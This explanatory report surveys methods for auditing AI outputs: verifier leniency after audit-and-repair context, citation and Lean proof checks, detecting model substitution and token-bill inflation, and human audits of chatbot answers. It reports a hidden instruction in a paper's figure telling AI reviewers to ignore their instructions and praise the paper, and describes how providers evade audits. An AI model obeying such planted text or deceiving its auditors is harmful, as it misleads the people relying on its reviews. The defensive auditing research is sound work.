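The two auditors are almost equally good at telling errors from correct outputs. Auditor B flags less, which gives it higher precision but makes it miss more errors. It looks better to anyone who sees only the flags, because a larger share of them are right.

Real auditors can differ in the same way. In the *ElementCheck* tests, GPT-4o-mini detected 56.1% of unsupported sentences with a false-alarm rate of 13.5%, and GPT-5.1 detected 79.8% with a false-alarm rate of 33.0%. GPT-5.1 had lower overall accuracy, 69.5% against 80.6%, because most of the sentences were supported and it flagged a third of those. The two models had nearly the same *d′*, 1.26 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.27 for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 flagged sentences much more readily, with a *c* of −0.20 against 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini.

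By contrast, the second search for uncertain parts of a sentence did improve GPT-4o-mini's discrimination, raising its *d′* from 0.61 to 1.27. These calculations assume bell curves of equal width, and *d′* is only a rough guide if that assumption is wrong.

### How an earlier audit shifts the threshold

In many automated systems, one model audits a piece of work, repairs what it flagged, and then audits the next piece in the same conversation. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether the earlier work changes the later verdicts. Three models with publicly available weights (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B) audited 465 step-by-step maths solutions that human annotators had found entirely correct, so every flag was a false alarm. Each model audited each solution eight times under each of five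 wordings of the instruction. The solution sometimes came alone and sometimes followed a completed audit and repair of a different problem, but the audit request was the same, character for character, in both cases.

The length of a conversation alone might change the verdicts, so the researchers also tried a filler exchange of the same length, in which the model restated a problem without solving it. Compared with this filler, the completed audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The filler itself made almost no difference on two of the models and slightly raised false alarms on the third.

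Four more controls tested parts of the earlier exchange separately. One deleted the repair, and another replaced it with a restatement of the audit's conclusion. An audit followed by a restatement still lowered false alarms relative to the filler, and the change stayed significant in 12 of 15 combinations after correction for multiple comparisons. An actual repair lowered them further than a restatement did, significantly in 10 of 15. Both the audit and the repair therefore seem to contribute to the reduction.

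The remaining controls used an earlier solution that contained a real error, followed either by its repair or by a restatement. They tested a rival explanation, that models drift towards the tone of the preceding conversation, in which case an earlier report of an error should make a model flag more. Ministral flagged less under all five wordings, by 4.1 to 5.9 points compared with the ordinary audit and repair. The results for the Qwen models are inconclusive, partly because 37 of Qwen3.6-27B's 50 "repairs" still ended by declaring the solution correct. No single part of the exchange accounts for the effect on all three models.

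To find out whether the models had become better auditors or only more lenient ones, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also had them audit 929 solutions with known errors. Compared with an audit that had no earlier exchange, *c* rose in all 15 combinations, significantly in 13. The change in *d′* was not significant in any of them. Under the main wording, Ministral's detection rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7% and its false-alarm rate from 69.1% to 62.6%. Its *d′* therefore rose from 1.37 to 1.40, and its *c* from −1.18 to −1.02. A small gain in discrimination remains possible, since the test for *d′* was half as sensitive as the test for *c*, and 13 of the 15 estimated changes in *d′* were positive.

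More lenience would be harmful if the lost flags had been useful. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's original false alarms and judged 41 to be simply wrong, 8 to be defensible on a stricter reading, and 1 to point to a probable mistake in the human label. In one of the wrong flags, Ministral confirmed that 5 trees with 6 lemons a year give 300 lemons in 10 years, but still flagged the handling of the units. Losing flags like that does little damage. Under the main wording, detection fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points across the three models while false alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points, so the shift was harmless and probably helpful at the rates where these auditors started. The hand check was limited to one model, one wording and one reader.

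The two Qwen models were better auditors when they reasoned before answering, with false-alarm rates that started at about 6% instead of 19% and 23%. The earlier audit and repair still removed nearly a fifth of the false alarms, but it no longer improved balanced accuracy.

The effect also may not extend to every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models in advance because their false-alarm rates barely responded to instructions to be strict or lenient. On one of them, the earlier audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. The study used only one maths benchmark and no leading commercial model. Even so, an operator who measured an auditor's rates in fresh conversations should measure them again once the auditor also does repairs. The test should include known errors, because a more lenient auditor could look better on precision alone.

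## The case for checks that need no judgment

A model auditor's verdict on a maths solution can change because the model repaired a different solution earlier in the same conversation. A database lookup, by contrast, returns the same record for the same identifier however many lookups came before, as long as the database hasn't changed. People who favour exact checks argue that asking a language model whether an identifier leads to a record, or whether a quoted sentence occurs in a document, adds unnecessary uncertainty to a question with a definite answer. They say auditors should save models for questions that require interpretation.

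Some of the uncertainty comes from how companies run their models. Kadaboina notes in *Pramāṇa* (2026) that commercial models can give different outputs for the same input even at their least random setting, partly because of rounding differences in shared hardware and partly because providers make unannounced updates. In Kadaboina's pilot, panels of model reviewers judged code for 100 programming problems. The same panel's false-alarm rate differed by about 40 percentage points from one collection of problems to another. This is weak evidence against model reviewers, since the collections' reference solutions may have been faulty or the prompts may have suited one collection better.

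People can also try to influence a model auditor directly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published biomechanics paper that contained a hidden instruction for any model reviewing it to ignore its other instructions and give a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. A program that compares identifiers does not follow instructions in the text it checks.

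### What each check establishes

To resolve an identifier, a program sends it to a registry and checks whether the registry returns a record. If it does, the identifier is real, but it may belong to a different work from the one named beside it. For example, the identifier attached to the vaccine claim resolved to the record of an eye study.

The next check therefore compares the title, authors, journal and year in the reference with those in the record. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) rates references that mix real and invented details as harder to catch than wholly invented ones, because an auditor has to cross-check several fields. Retraction Watch reports that the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial with 31 references, at least nine of which named articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. Some credited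 real scholars with articles they hadn't written, an error that a search for the scholars' names alone would have missed.

Software can apply a matching rule without judgment, but someone has to choose the rule. The checker in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) accepts a reference that scores at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to the closest real paper. Zhao and colleagues chose a different cut-off, and neither choice follows from the databases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which looked for fabricated references in computing education papers, didn't count a reference as fabricated just for leaving out some authors or the journal if the remaining details were right and identified a real work. A stricter rule would have produced a higher count from the same papers.

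A program can check a quotation by searching the cited document for the exact words. It has to ignore line breaks and hyphens, or it will reject genuine quotations from badly converted PDFs. If it also tolerates a missing word, it may accept a quotation that leaves out a "not". An exact match shows that the words are in the document, but not that they support the claim. In the guideline test, nearly all of Claude Opus 5's claims came with genuine quotations, but most of those quotations did not support the whole claim.

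Kadaboina's scheme stores a digital fingerprint of each source when an automated system consults it, so an auditor can tell whether the page has changed since. But it doesn't protect against someone who publishes a page of invented data and then cites it.

Recomputing a figure tests whether it follows from its inputs. Suppose a trial records 9 infections in the vaccinated group and 100 in the placebo group. If the groups are the same size, efficacy is 1 − 9/100, or 91%. If the vaccinated group has 10,000 people and the placebo group has 8,000, the infection rates are 0.09% and 1.25%, and efficacy is about 92.8%. An auditor whose program assumes equal groups would reject this correct figure. Even with the right formula, recomputing doesn't test whether the trial counted its infections properly.

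The usual exact check for software is to run it on inputs with known answers. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but the wrong one for 2100. Passing the first three tests shows only that the program works on those three inputs. Such tests are still useful because anyone can rerun them, and a failed test shows which input caused the failure.

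All of these checks concern only the record behind a claim, a limit Kadaboina states explicitly. A program can confirm that a laboratory value in a medical report matches the patient's file, and that a guideline contains the cited passage. The scheme leaves others to judge whether the diagnosis is right. If a source is missing, the scheme marks the claim as unverifiable and doesn't pass it.

### One hundred fabricated references at NeurIPS

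Lookup programs have found fabricated references that expert readers missed. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan of papers accepted by the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers. The tool flagged any reference it could not confirm through web search, academic databases such as PubMed and Google Scholar, or the reference's own identifier and link. GPTZero's staff then examined every flag, because real sources such as archival documents and very recent papers can also be missing from databases. They judged 100 references, in 53 papers, to be probable fabrications. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each of those 53 papers for the conference.

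The staff's part in this was essential. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a similar study of language-technology conferences, found an average of about 41 references per paper at one of them in 2024. If NeurIPS papers cite about as many works, GPTZero's tool checked about 200,000 references to find 100 fabrications. A tool that wrongly flagged just 1% of genuine references would have raised about 2,000 false alarms, or 20 for every fabrication.

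GPTZero's 100 fabricated references are also only the ones that somebody found. *HalluCitation Matters* calls its own results a lower bound because its researchers hand-checked only the references that an automatic step had listed as suspicious. Tests that reuse such lists have the same limit. *Hallucination Detector* ran its checker on GPTZero's 100 references. Every one is fabricated, so the test can measure a detection rate but not a false-alarm rate. It also contains no fabrications of the kind that GPTZero's lookup misses.

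Different teams can get very different counts of fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two studies of about 2.5 million papers each. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026. The other study estimated about 146,932 in 2025 alone, across four collections of papers. Some of the difference must come from the papers themselves, but a gap this large probably also reflects different rules for what to count. The *Lancet* audit also involved judgment. Retraction Watch notes that Topaz's group used AI to separate real fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles.

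### What a checked proof settles

Exact checking reaches furthest in mathematical proof. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, both the statement of a theorem and its proof are code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. It rejects any proof with a faulty step, however unreliable the model that wrote it. Unlike a set of software tests, a general proof covers every case the theorem describes, even when there are infinitely many.

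An auditor checking Lean proofs has to watch for a few loopholes. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and authors can add axioms that assume the difficult part. Software can list both.

OpenAI provided a very large test of this method on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation by late November. OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors.

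The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mistake invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing OpenAI, attributes the discovery to an internal audit, whereas Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

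The kernel would reject a formal proof whose argument depended on a wrong sign. Most of the manuscripts have not been formalised, so someone has to read them, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That seems right, since readers could then have started with results whose logic had already been checked.

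A Lean proof also does not show whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. A model could produce a correct proof of something mathematicians have known for decades.

### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

The kernel checks the proof of the statement in the file, but it can't check that this statement matches the claim the author made in English. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. A translator who overlooks this convention can prove a statement about differences that isn't the original claim. A translator can also add an assumption that makes the problem much easier, or add assumptions that contradict one another, which make any statement provable.

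The Lean community relies on review to check that formal statements match the original problems. On Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, the organisers review each new problem before adding it, while software alone checks the submitted proofs. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of conjectures written in Lean, asks users to report or correct statements that don't match the originals.

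This review can be much shorter than reading a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release that included a file that lists each main theorem, its location and the axioms it uses. A reader can check the translation by comparing 12 statements instead of reading 249 pages. The file gave its review status as "agent-reviewed", so a person still had to make that comparison.

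A different mismatch can arise between the formal proof and the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple written proof that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \geq -1$. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, while $p(0) = 1$. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the written proof into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Anyone who took the Lean check as approval of the written proof would have accepted a false argument.

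A model asked to formalise a proof keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement, so if the written argument is wrong, the code can pass only by using a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had announced in September that smooth solutions can break down in finite time, and published a paper and Lean code together. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order *m* using derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem in the code needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, which makes it a weaker estimate. For an estimate about pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different method.

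None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and the researchers say they don't claim it is. Anders Hansen, one of the three, believes the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can therefore rely on the code once someone has confirmed that its final statement is the right one, but a mathematician can't rely on it to reuse the paper's stronger lemma, because Lean has checked a weaker one.

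Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do that in every case. But their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a specialist from comparing one formal statement with one English sentence.

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if the developer publishes the files. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical basis of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it, and nobody else can check the proof until the company releases it.

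### How much the rules miss

In a small simulation, a program called Ancestor scores citations using rules in place of judgment. Each citation starts with 100 points and loses some for the age of the source, features of its web domain, appearing on a list of problematic domains, and certain words in its content. Ancestor rejects any citation that scores below a threshold. It also records the input, penalties, score and decision.

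Ancestor's developer first ran it on citations from a set of 100 that had passed a manual check, mostly from governments, journals and research institutions. It accepted all of them, with an average score of 96.59. The developer then drew citations at random from a mixed set, half genuine and half fabricated or conspiratorial, which gave about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones. Ancestor rejected 19, all of them fabricated, so its precision was 1.00. But it accepted the other 33 fabrications, so its detection rate was only 0.37.

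The rejected citations mostly had conspicuous signs, such as a suspect domain or the vocabulary of conspiracy theories. Fabricated health claims on ordinary-looking sites often lost too few points to fall below the threshold. The simulated version of Ancestor did not look up whether a cited work exists, so these figures are little evidence of how well lookup works. Its rules were exact in that they always gave the same score, but the score was a guess at reliability based on appearances. Checking whether an identifier resolves gives an exact answer to that question, while deducting points for an old source is exact only if the auditor cares about age itself.

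The simulation was also small and artificial, and it has not been peer-reviewed. The developer made up the fabrications by hand, and they differed in age from the genuine citations. The check raised no false alarms on 48 genuine citations, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. That rate would matter a great deal where fabrications are as rare as they were at NeurIPS.

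Even good lookups check only a small part of what readers care about. Most of the bad citations Jeong found, and all of those Onweller and colleagues found in GPT-5.4's reports, led to real pages that didn't support the claim. An auditor who only checked that links and identifiers resolve would have missed them. As more models search before they answer, wholly invented references may become a smaller share of bad citations.

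Defenders reply that the gaps in a set of rules can be found and measured. Ancestor's records show which penalties each of the 33 accepted fabrications received and how close each came to rejection. The developer could add a registry lookup, rerun the same citations and count how many more fabrications the program catches. But when a model auditor misses an error, its operator may not know whether the model misread the source, relied on what it had learned in training or reacted to the wording of the prompt.

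This is a good argument for using rules where they apply, but it is slightly overstated. The developer could identify those 33 only because the fabrications were labelled in advance. In ordinary use, the log would have listed 81 accepted citations with nothing to distinguish the bad ones. Measuring what a program misses takes planted errors or a hand-checked sample, as it does for a model. And no rule can close some gaps, since whether a passage supports a claim often depends on what the passage means.

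Exact checks can still reduce how much judgment an audit needs. In *Testing Our Foundations*, earlier matching had failed to link 904 references to a publisher's records. A title lookup matched all but 239, which people then searched for by hand. This saved almost three-quarters of the manual searches, at the risk of passing a fabricated reference that borrowed a real title. Ancestor's developer similarly proposes having software remove broken citations and retrieve the cited passages before a model judges whether they support the claims. The developer expects this combination to do better than either method alone but has not yet tested it.

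## Checking which model produced an output

A database lookup or a proof check gives the same result whichever model wrote the text, but someone who pays for a particular model may also want to know whether it produced the output. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, use the term model substitution for a provider that advertises one model and answers some or all requests with another. The replacement could be a smaller model, another company's model, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits and is cheaper to run. A provider might also substitute a model without intending fraud, for example by rerouting requests when the advertised model is overloaded.

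Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked whether "shadow APIs" secretly swap in other models. These unofficial services resell access to well-known models, often in places where the developers don't sell it. The researchers identified 17 such services, which appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three services by sending set questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

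A few of the 11 may be mistakes. Two matched a larger model than the one on sale (GPT-4o for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 for GPT-5-mini), and a seller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap. But when the researchers tested the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false mismatch, so most of the 11 are probably real.

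A provider can also overcharge without changing the answer. Developers of reasoning models usually hide most of the reasoning but bill for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a 326-token answer that came with 2,624 reasoning tokens, and *CoIn* (2025) reports that hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one. If a provider reported twice the true number, the customer would see the same text. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues got inflated counts past three proposed audits, all of which relied on evidence that the provider controlled.

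### Comparing samples of text

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is, but a provider can dictate the reply. When Cai and colleagues gave three other companies' models a system prompt saying that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models generally identified themselves as LLaMA.

Statistical tests compare many answers instead. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the question as a two-sample problem: could these two piles of text have come from the same source? The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. In the version that Cai and colleagues used, the similarity *k* of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the trusted copy and *y* and *y′* are answers from the service, the gap between the piles is

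$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

If one model wrote both piles, answers from different piles are as alike on average as answers from the same pile, so the gap is close to zero. To see how large a gap chance alone could produce, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two new piles and computes the gap again, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 12 of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012, and the service fails at the usual 5% threshold. An honest service would also fail about one test in 20 at that threshold.

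Text tests work well when the models are very different. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. When they trained classifiers to separate four models from their quantized copies, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The two-sample test also failed when a fifth of a service's answers came from a quantized copy and the rest from the original model. It rejected that service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject an honest one.

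A failed test doesn't always mean a different model. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model in 78% of trials and a small change in temperature (the setting that controls randomness) in only 8%. But it also flagged 61% of changes between minimal and high reasoning effort on the same model. That flag could be useful to a customer who had paid for high effort, but calling the change model substitution would be wrong.

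Passing the check is weak evidence too. On all three shadow services, the answers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, though one match was loose. Yet these services got about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the gap.

All of these tests also need many answers. They assess a service over some period, so the reader of a single paragraph about vaccines can't use them to find out which model wrote it.

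### Why exact comparison fails

A simpler check is to run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the texts, but these can differ even when the model is the same. Users can usually turn off random sampling, so the model always picks the token with the highest score. Cai and colleagues tried this with two models and 100 prompts, and the texts from commercial services never exactly matched the ones they generated themselves. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen-3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times without random sampling and produced 80 different texts.

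A major cause is the rounding that Kadaboina mentions. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A graphics processor adds a huge number of terms, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests it is processing.

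These differences are tiny. *MarginGate* (2026) found that they changed the chosen token only occasionally, typically when the two best candidates had nearly equal scores. But the model computes each later token from the text so far, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

Engineers can remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial system that reproduces outputs bit for bit, so an auditor can settle a dispute by checking whether two results are equal. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes enforcing exact reproduction only for tasks that need it, such as audits. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because exact agreement requires everyone to use the same chips and software, and providers use different ones.

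### Recomputing the answer token by token

The method in *DiFR* tolerates rounding by checking each token separately. Many systems sample a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and choosing the highest total. A number called the seed determines the whole sequence of noise, so the auditor can reproduce it exactly if the provider shares the seed.

The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass. At each position, let *t\** be the provider's token and *t̂* the token that the auditor's copy would have chosen. With scores *ℓ*, noise *g* and temperature *T*, the discrepancy is

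$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

The gap between the two candidate tokens is zero when they agree. A gap of 0.01 between near-equal candidates could easily come from rounding, whereas a gap of 3 suggests that the provider ran a different computation. Because the auditor's copy of the model always continues from the provider's actual text, one disagreement doesn't invalidate the comparison of later tokens.

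When both sides ran the model properly, more than 98% of tokens matched. Averaging the discrepancy over 300 tokens separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A milder compression, which affects only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

This check requires the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also requires the random seed, unless the auditor asks for answers without random sampling. A dishonest provider could then run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others.

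### Random audits with cryptographic proofs

A provider that won't release its weights could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the right computation without revealing the model, but these proofs are extremely slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

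*IMMACULATE* limits this overhead by having the provider prove only a few answers. The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full-precision model, which commits the provider to that model without disclosing it. For every request, the provider records the scores behind each token choice and returns a fingerprint of that record with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer until an answer arrives, then identifies itself and demands a proof.

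The provider then reruns the full-precision model, forcing it to choose the same tokens, and proves how far the recorded scores were from the reference scores at each step. One measure of distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In honest runs of LLaMA3-70B, this distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. The share was 1.7% when the provider stored numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and 11% when it substituted the much smaller LLaMA3-8B. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed a set distance.

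The number of audits follows from the same reasoning as the number of error-free outputs needed to show that errors are rare. If the provider cheats on a share *α* of requests, and the check catches a cheated request with probability *d*, a random audit exposes the cheating with probability *αd*. All *N* independent audits miss it with probability (1 − *αd*)ᴺ, and setting this equal to an acceptable risk *η* gives

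$$N = \frac{\log \eta}{\log(1-\alpha d)}.$$

For *α* = 0.1, *d* = 0.01 and *η* = 0.05, *N* is about 3,000. Total traffic doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 audits are enough whether the service answers a million requests a day or a billion. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests instead of 10%, however, the auditor needs about 30,000.

The measured values of *d* were mostly above 1%. With thresholds meant to flag at most one honest answer in 100,000, the check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model, and between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit copy. Three of the results on maths problems give these audit counts, again for *α* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.05:

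| Cheating on maths problems | *d* | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B in place of LLaMA3-70B | 42% | 70 |
| 8-bit copy of DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 10.3% | 290 |
| 8-bit copy of Qwen3-32B | 1.3% | 2,300 |

The formula assumes that one flag is enough to conclude that a provider is cheating. With 3,000 audits a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, an honest provider would face a false accusation about once a month. *IMMACULATE* therefore tolerates three flags a day, which makes false accusations very rare but also makes cheating harder to detect. If one audit in 1,000 exposes the cheating, 3,000 audits produce three flags on average, and the chance of a fourth is only about 35%. Catching the provider within one day with 95% probability would take about 7,750 audits. A provider that kept cheating at the same rate for a month would still almost certainly be caught.

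Recording the scores reduced honest providers' throughput by only 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, which is practical for a few thousand requests.

The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation from only a few thousand requests, none of which produced a false alarm. The prototype also produced its proofs inside a secure area of an ordinary processor, so the reported overhead doesn't apply to purely cryptographic proofs. The researchers did not test whether the check catches overbilling, but they argue mathematically that padding the token count is a form of model substitution, which the check should catch. Even if they are right, a provider could still inflate the bill with real tokens by letting the genuine model reason for longer than necessary.

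### What the auditor has to be given

Trusted hardware is another way to check which model produced an output. Some recent processors can isolate a computation and sign a record of which program and weights they ran. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

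The methods differ most in what they demand from the provider:

| Method | What the auditor compares against | What the provider must supply | Usable on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of text | Answers from a trusted copy or the official service | Nothing beyond normal access | Yes, if the official service is honest |
| Token-by-token recomputation | The weights and sampling code | Seeds for randomly sampled answers | Only by someone with the weights |
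| Trusted hardware | A fingerprint of the right model | Suitable chips and signed records | Yes |
| *IMMACULATE* | A fingerprint of the full-precision model | Logs, proofs and test runs to set the thresholds | Yes |

When auditing a reseller, an outsider can compare its outputs with those of the official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses official services as references in its test, which it applies to 16 models from 10 families. But when auditing the developer itself, an outsider has no separate copy of the model for comparison.

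A fingerprint of a secret model has a similar weakness. It can show that the provider keeps using the model it committed to, but if that model was weaker than the one it advertised, the provider would still pass every later audit. To catch this, someone the customers trust would have to examine the model when the provider commits to it.

The random audits also depend on the auditor staying hidden. An auditor in *IMMACULATE* has to reveal itself to demand a proof, so the provider learns which account and what kind of prompt the auditor used. The auditor would probably need new accounts and varied prompts for later audits.

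### Authentic outputs can be false

None of these methods checks whether an answer is right, and the advertised model can still give wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek's official service the same question about securities fraud three times, it answered incorrectly twice. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 16% of the medical questions wrong.

A substitute can also be nearly as accurate as the model it replaces. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, although Qwen did much worse on competition maths.

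A reader who knows which model wrote a paragraph can tell which published error rates apply, such as those Onweller and colleagues measured, but can't tell from that alone which of the paragraph's claims are wrong.

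## The case for human auditors and public samples

Some errors in a model's output are visible only to a person who knows the subject. In 2025, ChatGPT told VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. Both numbers appear in the cited source, so a program that searched for them would have passed the sentence. But the researchers had recorded 219 disasters and had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. VRT's journalists caught the mistake while rating answers for the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of public broadcasters.)

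People who favour human audits want someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the product to judge a sample of outputs and publish the results. They don't expect ordinary readers to do this. Feedback from the journalists in the EBU and BBC study suggests checking a single answer can take several hours. If a small group checks a sample once and publishes the questions, answers and verdicts, everyone else can use the findings and recheck any they doubt. *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, compares the public interest in reliable chatbots to that in accurate broadcasters and government statistics.

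### Three audits of chatbot answers

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the EBU, the BBC and their partners put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters took part, in 18 countries and 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added their own questions, which brought the total to 3,062 answers. The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether opinion was distinct from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

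Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. One Copilot answer to a Dutch broadcaster named Francis as the current pope and also gave 21 April as the date of his death. Gemini raised the totals considerably, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%.

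Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit of chatbots' health answers in the journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they had asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five fields, and two experts rated the 250 answers. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended questions.

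In August, Full Fact (2026) described a trial in which its staff asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had written about the claim. The charity counted dozens of major errors.

For the second report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July. They annotated the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact calls the results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated figures as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

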